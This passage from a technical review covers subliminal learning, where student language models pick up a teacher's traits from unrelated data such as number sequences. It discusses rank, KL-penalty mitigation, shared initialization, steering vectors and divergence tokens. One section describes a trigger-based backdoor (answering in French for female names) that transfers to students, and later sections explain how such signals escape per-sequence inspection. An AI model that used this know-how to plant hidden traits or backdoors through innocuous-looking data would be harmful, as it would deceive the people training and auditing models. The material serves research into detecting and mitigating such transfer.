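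Larger datasets also mean more training steps, so Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 examples 40 times. This took about 6,000 steps, compared with about 780 for two passes over 25,800 examples. The students could reproduce their training sequences within a few passes, and their preference for cats kept rising slowly. But at the higher ranks it never reached the level seen with 25,800 distinct examples, so most of the benefit of a larger dataset came from the additional examples.

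The forum post relates this to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Many traits are compatible with a few of these tokens, but only the teacher's actual trait is compatible with all of them. New examples add more divergence tokens, while repeated examples don't. The post acknowledges that this doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data. Based on the projection result, the reason may be that a small adapter has fewer directions for the data to determine.

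Weight counts greatly overstate how much more data full fine-tuning needs. It adjusts about 1,500 times as many weights as a rank-2 adapter. If a rank-2 student needs 10,000 examples and the requirement grew in proportion, full fine-tuning would need about 15 million, but a million was enough. Many weight directions probably have so little effect on the numbers that training hardly moves along them.

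### The simplicity hypothesis

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization, their general term for these constraints, favours simple solutions, and that making a pretrained model prefer an animal is a simple change. If so, a more complicated trait should transfer best under a weaker constraint, because a very small adapter cannot represent it.

They tested this in the digit experiment by giving students LoRA updates of different ranks. Transfer rose with rank, peaked between ranks 8 and 64 and then weakened. With enough noise images, it levelled off at about rank 16 instead. Up to that rank, a student's accuracy closely followed the accuracy of its teacher with the teacher's update cut to the same rank. Ordinary training on labelled digits also needed a rank of 8 to 16 to reach full accuracy. Classifying ten digits apparently requires about that many directions, whereas a preference for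 one animal may require only one or two.

A second digit experiment is more persuasive because Feng and colleagues set the teacher's complexity in advance by limiting its update to a given rank. As the student's rank increased, its accuracy stopped rising near the teacher's rank. With a rank-1 teacher, transfer was flat at low student ranks and fell at high ones, as it did for animal preferences.

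The decline at high rank has at least two possible causes in this network. Sixty thousand noise images give at least 120,000 constraints, and a rank-64 student has about 117,000 adjustable numbers. Above that rank, which is roughly where the peak ends, the images cannot determine the whole update. The match may be a coincidence, since many of the constraints nearly duplicate one another. Part of the decline also disappeared when students trained for five times as many steps, so some high-rank students had not finished learning.

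Feng and colleagues tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a specific trigger, in language models. The teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its students were trained to match its full next-token probabilities on number sequences, and the backdoor transferred best to LoRA students of rank 3 to 8. Fully fine-tuned students did not acquire it, even though they matched the teacher's probabilities as well as the LoRA students did. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the students were not trained on sampled labels. Full fine-tuning must have produced a different change that fitted the same data, which the projection result allows.

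By one measure, the teacher's update for this backdoor seems to need about three directions, which fits the best student ranks. But there was only one teacher, and its adapter had rank 8, so the best student rank might instead reflect the teacher's rank. The same group taught a teacher to count letters, and that skill transferred about equally well from rank 1 to rank 128. The hypothesis is plausible, but testing it requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on which ranks transfer the trait.

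### Penalties as protection

*Liminal Training* (2025) proposed a penalty for the opposite purpose. In two small Qwen models, the trait appeared in a sharp spike within the first 10 to 20 steps. The remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to the original model's and is relaxed as training goes on.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this method on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The student minimizes

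$$L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original model}\,\|\,\text{student}),$$

where both models predict the tokens of the teacher's replies. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes and then falls steadily to zero. One set of students trained on 7,500 number sequences at rank 8, and another on 1,024 worked solutions to school mathematics problems at rank 64.

| Training data | Trait gain, ordinary training | Trait gain, liminal training |
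|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Mathematics solutions | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that an answer begins with the teacher's animal. On average, liminal training reduced useful learning only slightly. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by 22.2 points with it and by 23.0 without it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, accuracy rose by 7.3 points less with liminal training.

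These figures are averages over all of training, so a method that only delayed the trait would also score well. Kitkana and Arora found such a delay in the digit network. When they applied the same schedule to the three auxiliary outputs, the students' accuracy on digits fell only from 55.28 to 48.97 per cent. The penalty weakened the alignment between the imitation and digit gradients during the first pass, but as the penalty relaxed, the loss on digits began to fall faster.

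The linearized model predicts this. Near the starting weights, the KL penalty depends on the same Fisher matrix $F$ as imitation does, apart from a softening of the probabilities that the method applies. The student's step is therefore about

$$\eta F\big(\Delta_T-(1+\lambda)\Delta_S\big).$$

At the first step, $\Delta_S$ is zero, so the penalty has no effect. With $\lambda=1$, the student settles at half the teacher's movement in every visible direction. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the student moves on toward the full projection. In the two-weight network, the imitated output would stop at 1 and later continue to 2, where it would have ended without a penalty.

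Half the movement can still make a large difference to a probability. If the full movement raised the chance of naming a cat from 1 to 50 per cent, half the movement in log-odds would raise it to only about 9 per cent. A short run might also end before the student catches up.

One result from Yanagisawa and colleagues does not fit the linear account. They trained a student on mathematics solutions written in French and then asked it questions in English. After ordinary training, an average of 74.6 per cent of its answers were in French, up from 5.5 per cent before training. When the penalty was applied only during the first pass, the average was 7.3 per cent. A linear student would have caught up during the two unpenalized passes, so the early part of training must have had a lasting effect. However, the French was visible in the training data, so this is not subliminal learning in the usual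 sense. The group also tried to transfer misaligned behaviour but could not reliably induce it, so the method remains untested on the traits that cause most concern.

### Whether the penalty results conflict

Feng and colleagues penalized the weights, which removes mostly the weak, noisy directions and can leave the trait relatively stronger. Liminal training instead penalizes changes in the predictions that carry the teacher's signal. In the linearized model, this shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it does not make the signal easier to distinguish from the noise.

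But penalties on predictions do not always weaken transfer. Feng and colleagues trained students on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, chosen because a prompt about loving owls made the preferred answer relatively more likely. The training method, direct preference optimization, has a setting $\beta$ that controls how closely the student's predictions stay to the original model's. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the owl preference, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of the gain. Accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving at 0.64, so a strong penalty could suppress the owl preference without harming the intended task. The effect of rank is less settled in this setting. The forum post found that transfer rose with rank, whereas the later paper found low-rank adapters more effective than full fine-tuning.

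The two studies also used different ranks. Feng and colleagues added weight penalties at ranks 128 and 256, where students without the penalties had failed to acquire the preference. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained on numbers at rank 8, where transfer already works with little data, so there was less noise for an additional constraint to remove and more of the trait for it to suppress. Running both penalties at ranks 8 and 256 on the same number sequences would show how much of the disagreement comes from the type of penalty and how much from the rank.

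## Students that start from different weights

Rank, penalties and data affect how much a student gains from sharing its teacher's starting weights. Without a shared start, the one-step theorem does not apply, but some students still acquire the trait. To explain these cases, we have to compare what the two networks compute, because the distance between their weights is not very meaningful.

### Two starting points

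Suppose the teacher starts at $\theta_T$ and moves by $\Delta_T$, while the student starts at $\theta_S$. Let $J_T$ and $J_S$ be the Jacobians of the imitated outputs at these two points. The gap between the networks before imitation is then

$$g\approx\big[f(\theta_T)-f(\theta_S)\big]+J_T\Delta_T.$$

With a shared start, the bracket is zero. Here it is the difference between two untrained networks, so the student has to copy the teacher's random starting function as well as the changes that training made to it. The inner product of the student's first step with the teacher displacement becomes

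$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\approx\eta\,(J_S\Delta_T)^\top(J_T\Delta_T)+\eta\,(J_S\Delta_T)^\top\big[f(\theta_T)-f(\theta_S)\big].$$

Neither term is a square, so either can be negative.

We could instead ask whether the student moves along the straight line to the teacher's final weights. Li and colleagues' expansion around the student's current weights gives a square for that direction, but only if the two networks are already close. Two independent random draws of a large weight matrix differ by about 141 per cent of the matrix's size, whereas training moved the first layer of Chauhan and Shah's teacher by 41 per cent. Most of the distance between such networks is therefore unrelated to what the teacher learned.

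### Reordering the hidden units

Even between networks that compute the same function, the distance can be large. Consider a network with two hidden units and output

$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x).$$

With weights $(1,-1)$, the network outputs $|x|$. Swapping the two units gives weights $(-1,1)$ and the same output, although the squared distance between the two sets of weights is 8. A student that moved in a straight line from one set to the other would temporarily lose the function it already had, because the output at the midpoint, $(0,0)$, is zero for every input. Imitation would not move the student at all, because its outputs already match the teacher's.

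The same holds for any hidden layer, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 256 units has about $10^{507}$ possible orders.

Reordering hidden units does not affect training either, because gradient descent and Adam apply the same rule to every weight. If we take a student that shares its teacher's starting weights, shuffle its hidden units and train it on the same batches, it computes the same function as the unshuffled student at every step, so it acquires exactly as much of the trait. Its weights approach a shuffled copy of the teacher's and can stay far from the teacher's own. A student therefore does not need starting weights identical to its teacher's to acquire the trait.

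A student with independent random weights is not a shuffled copy, so this argument does not show that it will learn the trait. With enough capacity, it can learn to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs, but whether it also learns to classify digits depends on how its hidden layers connect those outputs to the digit outputs.

### Sharing only the output heads

Brockers and colleagues tested which parts of the network have to match. Their standard network has 271,892 weights, about 2 per cent of them in the auxiliary and digit heads. They gave one part of the student new random weights before imitation, varied the number of auxiliary outputs and averaged the results over 20 seeds.

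| Part with new random weights | Effect on the student's digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer or both | Lower, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Digit head | Chance at every number of auxiliary outputs |

In the most favourable set-up, a student with entirely new hidden layers reached 96.82 per cent on test digits and its teacher 96.86, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The student copied 500 auxiliary outputs for 5,000 steps, each with 1,000 fresh noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's digit head and the student's auxiliary head at their shared starting values.

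Some transfer occurs even when the student's hidden layers differ in design from the teacher's. Students that shared only the heads with the teacher, and had one hidden layer fewer or one more, still learned something about digits. So did a student with two convolutional layers and nearly the same number of weights as its teacher. These students copied 10 or 50 auxiliary outputs, and their accuracy stayed far below the teacher's. Transfer was also weaker on harder tasks. On sets of handwritten characters with 2 to 47 classes, student accuracy fell much faster than teacher accuracy as the number of classes grew.

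Students with a very narrow or very wide first layer did badly. Brockers and colleagues think the narrow students could not express the teacher's function and the wide ones overfitted the noise. Overfitting is doubtful because every batch contained new noise images. The wide students also had a higher loss on the auxiliary outputs, which could mean that the fixed learning rate or the number of steps did not suit them.

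### Why a new digit head leaves the student at chance

Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an independent random digit head averages exactly 10 per cent accuracy. Imitation never changes this head, and its ten rows are random draws from the same distribution, so every assignment of rows to digits is equally likely. For any test image, the highest-scoring row therefore belongs to the correct digit with probability one tenth. This holds even if the student has copied the teacher's hidden layers perfectly.

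A single student can still do better by luck. In an idealized case, the hidden layers separate the ten digits perfectly and the random head gives each digit a different label. The head then relabels the digits at random, and about a quarter of all such relabellings get at least two digits right. One student with 20 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

### The subspace argument

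For students that share both heads but have unrelated hidden layers, Brockers and colleagues explain transfer by looking at the last hidden layer, which has $d$ units.

1. Training shifts the teacher's activations for images of digit $c$ by some amount $\mu$ in the direction $\hat\omega_c$, the direction of that digit's row $\omega_c$ in the digit head.
2. The $m$ rows of the auxiliary head span a subspace $A$ of the activation space. The auxiliary outputs depend only on the part of the activations that lies in $A$, so imitation can make the student match that part and provides no information about the rest.
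3. The student therefore acquires the shift $\mu P_A\hat\omega_c$, where $P_A$ is the projection onto $A$.
4. The shared digit head turns this shift into a change of $\mu\,\omega_c^\top P_A\hat\omega_c$ in the score for digit $c$. This change cannot be negative, and for random heads it is about $m/d$ of the teacher's.

The student's activations outside $A$ remain untrained and add noise to its scores. With 256 hidden units, 50 auxiliary outputs reveal about 20 per cent of the shift, while the random rows for 500 outputs span the whole space. In the most favourable set-up, matching the auxiliary outputs therefore forced the student to match the teacher's entire last hidden layer on noise images, and this match evidently carried over to digits.

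Brockers and colleagues' best students did not share hidden layers with the teacher. That result goes further than their own summary, in which they write that good performance requires both a shared initialization and a shared auxiliary head.

Shared hidden layers probably help most when there are few auxiliary outputs. A step that corrects one auxiliary output also changes activations outside $A$. These side effects partly follow the changes that training made in the teacher if the two networks have the same Jacobian, but not if their hidden layers are unrelated. This could explain how a student with a shared start reached about 83 per cent by copying a single output, which the subspace argument alone would not predict.

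### A perturbed auxiliary head

Brockers and colleagues also studied the opposite case, where the hidden layers match but the auxiliary heads differ. They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\delta$ to each weight of the student's auxiliary head.

Let $\sqrt\beta$ be the typical length of a row of the head. The noise added to that row has length of about $\sqrt d\,\delta$ and, in a high-dimensional space, is nearly perpendicular to it. The old row and the noise therefore form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the new row as the long side. With

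$$r=\frac{\sqrt d\,\delta}{\sqrt\beta},$$

the cosine of the angle between the old row and the new one is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Brockers and colleagues show that the average cosine between the student's update and the teacher displacement falls by the same factor:

$$\cos(\Delta_S^{\text{perturbed}},\Delta_T)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\cos(\Delta_S,\Delta_T)}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

In the standard network, $d$ is 256 and $\beta$ is about one third, so $r$ is about $28\,\delta$. Noise of 0.01 leaves 96 per cent of the original alignment. Noise of 0.036, as large as a typical weight in the head, leaves at most 71 per cent.

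Using more noise images does not remove this error, because the student is trained on all of them through the same turned head. Adding auxiliary outputs does not remove it either, as long as they are far fewer than the hidden units, because the noise turns every row by about the same angle.

The formula is an upper bound for small perturbations at the start of training. In students trained for one pass, the first hidden layer followed it well, but alignment in the second layer fell faster. Brockers and colleagues suspect that the cause is a term the bound leaves out. The perturbed head gives different outputs even for activations the two networks share, so the student also corrects errors unrelated to anything the teacher learned. The bracketed term in the formula for two starting points reflects the same problem.

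With longer training, the auxiliary head can partly recover if the student's hidden layers match the teacher's. Training the head then amounts to a linear regression that predicts the teacher's auxiliary outputs from activations similar to the teacher's, and the best fit is close to the teacher's own head. In principle, even a completely random auxiliary head therefore allows some transfer. If the hidden layers are also new, their activations no longer correspond to the teacher's, and the regression does not recover the teacher's head. The digit head cannot recover in either case.

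### Why the digit experiments seem to disagree

Li and colleagues concluded that the student and teacher must start from the same weights, because their student stayed at chance when the teacher had started from different ones. They say only that this teacher had a different initial state, which most likely means that both output heads differed too. If so, the different digit head alone explains the failure, and the experiment does not show whether the hidden layers have to match.

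| Student | Hidden layers | Auxiliary head | Digit head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, shared start | Shared | Shared | Shared | 75.16% |
| Li and colleagues, different start | New | Probably new | Probably new | 9.52% |
| Brockers and colleagues, most favourable set-up | New | Shared | Shared | 96.82% |
| Chauhan and Shah, shared start | Shared | Shared | Shared | 64.3% |
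| Chauhan and Shah, new auxiliary head | Shared | New | Shared | 38.0% |
| Chauhan and Shah, two new heads | Shared | New | New | 9.3% |

The networks differ in size and in the number of auxiliary outputs, so we can compare accuracies only within each group's experiments. Still, every student in the table known to have shared its teacher's digit head learned to classify digits, and the others stayed at chance.

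### The representation-alignment account

Chauhan and Shah asked whether transfer depends on how much the auxiliary outputs reveal about digits or on how closely the two networks' hidden representations align. To separate these, they averaged the auxiliary outputs of several teachers with different starting weights. The outputs carried about 1.84 bits of information about the digit whether they came from one teacher or five, but the student's accuracy fell from 64.3 per cent with one teacher to 34.8 with two and 19.8 with five. Information about the digit is therefore not enough for transfer if the student's digit head cannot use it.

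They also measured alignment directly with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to one another. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if we reorder or rotate the hidden units. They set the teacher's starting weights to the student's plus $\lambda$ times an independent random set, using 16 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5. As $\lambda$ rose, CKA and student accuracy both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.98.

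This correlation does not show that misaligned hidden layers caused the failure, because raising $\lambda$ also changes the direction of both output heads. The cosine between the teacher's and student's starting heads is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, the same factor as in the perturbed-head bound. At $\lambda=1.5$, which Chauhan and Shah treat as effectively independent, the cosine is still 0.55.

Transfer also doesn't stop at a fixed CKA value. In the sweep over $\lambda$, accuracy had fallen about halfway at a CKA of 0.85. When Chauhan and Shah raised the teacher's learning rate, accuracy was already at chance at a CKA of 0.89. CKA can also be high when the heads are incompatible with the hidden layer. If we reorder the units of the last hidden layer but leave the heads unchanged, the CKA with the original network is 1, but the digit scores are wrong.

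*Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025) also reports that a high overall score did not ensure strong transfer. Transformers with different base models had a CKA above 0.90, but transfer between them was much weaker than between copies of the same base model. The paper attributes the difference to the subspace that carries the trait, which aligned well only between models with the same base. This agrees with the subspace argument, in which only directions that affect both the imitated outputs and the trait matter.

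### Language models with different starting weights

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests these conditions in language models. It uses Pythia-160M and variants of it, some trained from the same starting weights on the same data in a different order, and others with both the starting weights and the data order changed. The released models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers retrained two models themselves. They repeated the experiment with OLMo models of about a billion weights, some of which were pretrained on different corpora.

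The teachers preferred dogs, cats, lions or pigs in the Pythia experiments and elephants in the OLMo experiments. For each pair of models and choice of training settings, the researchers trained a control student on numbers from the teacher's untuned base model, as they did when comparing optimizers.

The main test counts the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did for the same model pair and animal.

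1. Group the students by pair of models and training settings. Each group usually has ten students of biased teachers and one control.
2. Find the highest probability that any control for the pair gives to the animal, and count the students above it.
3. In each group, choose at random which student to call the control, then repeat the count.
4. Do this 20,000 times, to see how large the count becomes when the labels mean nothing.

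Counting high scores makes sense here because transfer between different models may succeed only with a minority of settings, which an average could hide.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: above every control | Pythia: median gain among these | OLMo: above every control | OLMo: median gain among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
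| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

In every row, the count was far higher than with random labels, with a p-value of 0.00005, the lowest possible for this test. For Pythia models that shared neither property, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. With random labels, the count exceeded 586 only 5 per cent of the time. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of 160 and 410 million weights and between Pythia and OLMo. These pairs cannot share starting weights, because their layers have different sizes.

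The test shows that transfer occurs under some settings, but it does not measure the typical effect size. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. The median of 0.8 points also pools animals with very different results. The median for dogs was 5.6 points, and the largest gain was 61.1. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that had made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, though the OLMo students got only slightly worse.

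In Pythia, transfer was significantly stronger between models with the same starting weights than between models with different ones, even after the models had been fully pretrained on differently ordered data. Sharing only the data order brought no clear benefit. In OLMo, shared starting weights had no detectable effect when the models were trained on different corpora.

The pattern changed when students learned from soft labels, where each student wrote continuations of ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on them. In Pythia-160M, every student gained more of the preference than its control, and students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. Across larger models and other model families, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

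However, the full probabilities include those for the animal's own name, so part of this training teaches the trait directly. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, some transfer remained between copies of Pythia-160M, but almost none from Pythia-160M to the 410-million-weight model. The soft-label results are therefore weaker evidence that traits pass between models through unrelated outputs.

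Compatible heads could explain why number sequences can transfer a trait between separately pretrained models. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the output weights for number tokens act as the auxiliary head and those for trait words act as the digit head. Random heads in digit networks match only if researchers copy them, but two language models trained on similar text could learn similar relations between numbers and words on their own. Nobody has tested whether this explains the Pythia and OLMo results. The pair from different families has similar tokenizers, so it does not show what happens when the vocabularies differ.

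### Good teachers and good students

Swapping the teacher and student can greatly change how much of a trait passes between two models. One retrained copy of Pythia-160M passed its dog preference strongly to two near-identical models but acquired little when either was its teacher. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

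The researchers studied this asymmetry by saving Pythia models at 13 points in pretraining and training a student from each point on numbers from a teacher at every point. They described transfer from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$ as

$$M_{ts}\approx a_t\,b_s+c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the checkpoint's strength as a teacher, $b_s$ is its responsiveness as a student, and the last term is a bonus for checkpoints close together in pretraining. The product alone explained 85 to 97 per cent of the variation in 13 such grids, and adding the bonus raised this to between 95 and 98 per cent. The formula also predicted results left out of the fit, and it worked in three of four OLMo models.

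We would expect two factors when the Jacobians differ, because the teacher's signal depends on how much its training changes the imitated outputs ($J_T\Delta_T$), while the student's response depends on $J_S$. Swapping the models changes both. However, the formula only describes the measurements, and the experiment did not measure any Jacobians.

The ability to teach and the ability to learn also develop at different times. With soft labels, a teacher from pretraining step 2,000 could pass its preference to students from much later steps, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. We therefore can't tell from weak transfer between two copies of a model whether it is a poor teacher or a poor student, and it may still exchange traits with other models.

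A student usually has the greater advantage when it shares its teacher's base model. In 72 comparisons, the researchers kept the Pythia teachers and the numbers they generated fixed and changed only the student's base model. In 70 of them, the student with the teacher's base model stayed ahead throughout training. In the other two, a student with a different base model overtook it late in a long training run.

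### What the student needs

In the digit network, the digit head is the only part that must always match the teacher's, because without that match average accuracy is exactly chance. The student also needs either hidden layers close to the teacher's or a matching auxiliary head. A complete shared start provides all of these and works with few auxiliary outputs, so it can look like a requirement.

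For transfer to occur, the student's hidden layer has to connect the imitated outputs to the trait in roughly the way the teacher's does. The student's heads do not need to have the same numbers in the same places as the teacher's, because shuffling the last hidden layer reorders the columns of both heads without affecting transfer.

Transfer between language models does not require the same starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. When the student sees only sampled numbers, however, transfer is far stronger if the student and teacher share the whole pretrained model. It is not yet known whether their output layers must be similar in some way. One way to test this would be to measure the inner products between the output weights for numbers and for animal names in many pairs of models, then check whether the pairs with the most similar inner products also show the most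 transfer.

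## What the theory predicts for trait leakage in language models

A teacher that prefers cats only because of its system prompt has a displacement $\Delta_T$ of zero, so the inner product of $\Delta_T$ with any step the student takes is also zero. The one-step theorem therefore holds trivially. To apply the theory, we need another way to describe how the teacher differs from the student.

### The prompt as a vector

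On a request $x$, the system prompt $s$ changes the teacher's outputs by

$$g(x)=f(s,x;\theta_0)-f(x;\theta_0).$$

The student's first step is still $\eta J^\top g$, but we can no longer replace $g$ with $J\Delta_T$. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Camila Blank and colleagues instead treat the prompt as a steering vector, a fixed direction $v$ added to the model's internal activations. The gap is then about $G(x)\,v$, where $G(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those activations. If the student could train only an added vector of its own, initialized at zero, it would start from the same point as this teacher, and the old proof would hold with $G$ in place of $J$.

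A real student changes its weights instead. Consider one layer that computes activations $h=Wz$ from its input $z$. A squared-loss step on requests $x_i$, where the layer's inputs are $z_i$, changes the activations at a new input by

$$\Delta h\approx\eta\sum_i (z_i\cdot z)\,G_i^\top G_i\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v^\top\Delta h\approx\eta\sum_i (z_i\cdot z)\,\|G_i v\|^2.$$

The squares cannot be negative, so the student moves along $v$ if the layer's input at test time has a positive inner product with its inputs during training. With sampled tokens, the variance of the logit changes replaces each square in the average step. This argument is a simplified extension of the proof, not a published theorem, and it treats one layer and one token position at a time. Its guarantee depends on context, unlike that of the original theorem.

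### Tests of the steering account

Blank and colleagues tested their proposal on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. They estimated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt, and the student's vector as the average change that fine-tuning made to its activations. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily, while for a student of an unbiased teacher it stayed at about 0.1. They then intervened on each vector.

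| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the untuned model | The model names the animal much more often |
| Reset the student's activations along its vector to the untuned model's values | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | New students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add the teacher's vector to an unprompted model while it writes numbers | New students acquire the preference |

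The interventions on the teacher support the account more strongly than those on the student. In Qwen, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing the vector left some of the preference. Averaging over requests omits any part of the prompt's effect that varies between requests, which may explain the rest of the preference.

Students also learned to imitate teachers that had random vectors added to their activations. The students' activations shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, and they predicted the teacher's number sequences better, but they acquired no recognizable trait. The theory predicts this imitation because the sum of squares does not depend on what the added vector $v$ means. A trait appears only if moving along $v$ also changes the model's answers to ordinary questions.

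That suggests a way to predict which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the untuned Qwen model and measured how often it named the animal. This rate had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a trained student named the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untuned model, and those preferences did not transfer.

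Angela Tang, Vishesh Anand and Gonçalo Paulo found a similar correlation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference. In their Pythia models, a vector that works well may mostly indicate that the teacher is strongly biased.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute the account for prompted teachers. They trained students of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on numbers from teachers that had either a steering vector or a prompt. With a steered teacher, the student's activations changed in almost the same direction as the vector, most clearly at the steered layer. With a prompted teacher, they found no such match at any layer, although the teacher's preference transferred at least as well.

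However, the two groups compared their students with different vectors. Blank and colleagues took theirs from the prompt that created the preference. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from the request to "Tell me about" an animal, and subtracted the average over 55 animals. A vector for the topic of cats may not match one for loving cats. Hadley and Gultepe also could not recover the preference by training a single vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the steering account. Sampling noise might explain that failure, or the prompt might have an effect that no single vector can reproduce.

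Amjith and colleagues found evidence for a constant vector in a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They averaged the changes fine-tuning had made at text tokens and added this average to every token of the untuned model. This moved the model's representations of unrelated images toward the trait about twice as far as fine-tuning had.

### What the student learns from samples

Soft labels reveal a small change at every position, so students need few distinct texts. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities and got about 90 per cent as much transfer from a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, as from 20,000.

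The student learns much more from some positions than from others. Suppose the teacher always writes its most likely token, and its prompt raises the logit of the digit 3 by 0.2 relative to 7. If the untuned model's logit for 7 is 0.1 higher than for 3, the teacher writes 3 instead. If it is 2 higher, the teacher still writes 7, so the prompt doesn't change the text. The 3 in the first case is called a divergence token. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that leaving these rare tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

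The first-order argument leads to the same prediction. When two teachers have written the same text so far and choose the same next token, that token gives their students the same gradient, so only a divergence token can make the students differ. If the teacher samples at random instead, every position contains some information, but the $p(1-p)$ factor from the one-step proof still gives more weight to positions where the model is uncertain.

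*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested divergence tokens in three other models with 1 to 7 billion weights. About 10 per cent of the tokens were divergence tokens. Overall, these tokens separated the useful data from the rest better than any gradient-based score in the comparison.

Those scores are close to the quantities in this theory. One is the cosine between the gradient on a number token and the gradient on an answer that names the animal, a normalized entry of the kernel. It had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. EK-FAC, a score that also corrects for the curvature of the loss, did much better. For a Qwen student of a dog-loving teacher, the 10% of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores produced as strong a preference as the whole dataset, although they included only a fifth of the divergence tokens.

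The projection formula may explain why the correction helps. Its factor $K^{-1}$ makes a similar correction for a long training run, whereas a raw inner product describes only the first step. Weckbecker and colleagues took their gradients at the biased model's final weights rather than at the shared start, so this comparison is only indirect support.

### Number frequencies

Tang and colleagues asked whether the order of the numbers matters. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 replies. They then replaced every number in an untuned model's replies with an independent draw from those frequencies, so the new numbers did not depend on the request or on the numbers before them.

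In three versions of Pythia-160M, students of these sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer across four traits. In four OLMo models with about a billion weights, they kept only 5 to 36 per cent. Earlier groups found that related changes, such as shuffling the numbers, destroyed most of the effect in instruction-tuned models. A constant vector that made some numbers more likely in every context would change the overall frequencies, but in the larger models much of the signal apparently depends on which numbers came before.

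The difference in frequencies can be too small to notice. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable.

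An accuracy of 53 per cent may be enough for a student that trains on thousands of sequences. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, 53 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations per sequence. Averaging over 10,000 sequences reduces the noise by a factor of 100, so the same difference becomes about ten standard deviations. A person or a classifier that inspects sequences one at a time could easily miss this difference.

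### The log-linear account

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe how such weak signals add up without referring to weights at all. They assume that we can represent each system prompt $s$ by a vector $\phi(s)$, and each pair of a request $p$ and a reply $r$ by a vector $\psi(p,r)$, such that

$$\log\Pr[r\mid p,s]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle.$$

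The vectors have around 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible replies. The cat prompt changes a reply's log-probability by about $\langle\psi(p,r),v_s\rangle$, where $v_s=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$ and $\phi(\varnothing)$ represents an empty prompt. This change is slightly positive or negative for almost every reply, even one that has nothing to do with cats. Training the student on many replies for which the change is positive should move its default vector toward $v_s$, so that the student behaves as if it had the cat prompt.

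A prompted teacher's replies have the right sign on average. The prompt changes each reply's log-probability, and the mean change over the teacher's replies is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the untuned model's, which cannot be negative. Over the untuned model's own replies, the mean change is minus the KL divergence in the other direction, so it cannot be positive. The average difference between the student's data and the control student's data is therefore the sum of the two divergences. For a weak prompt, this sum is approximately the variance of the log-probability changes, which also appeared in the one-step proof for sampled tokens, so the two accounts agree closely.

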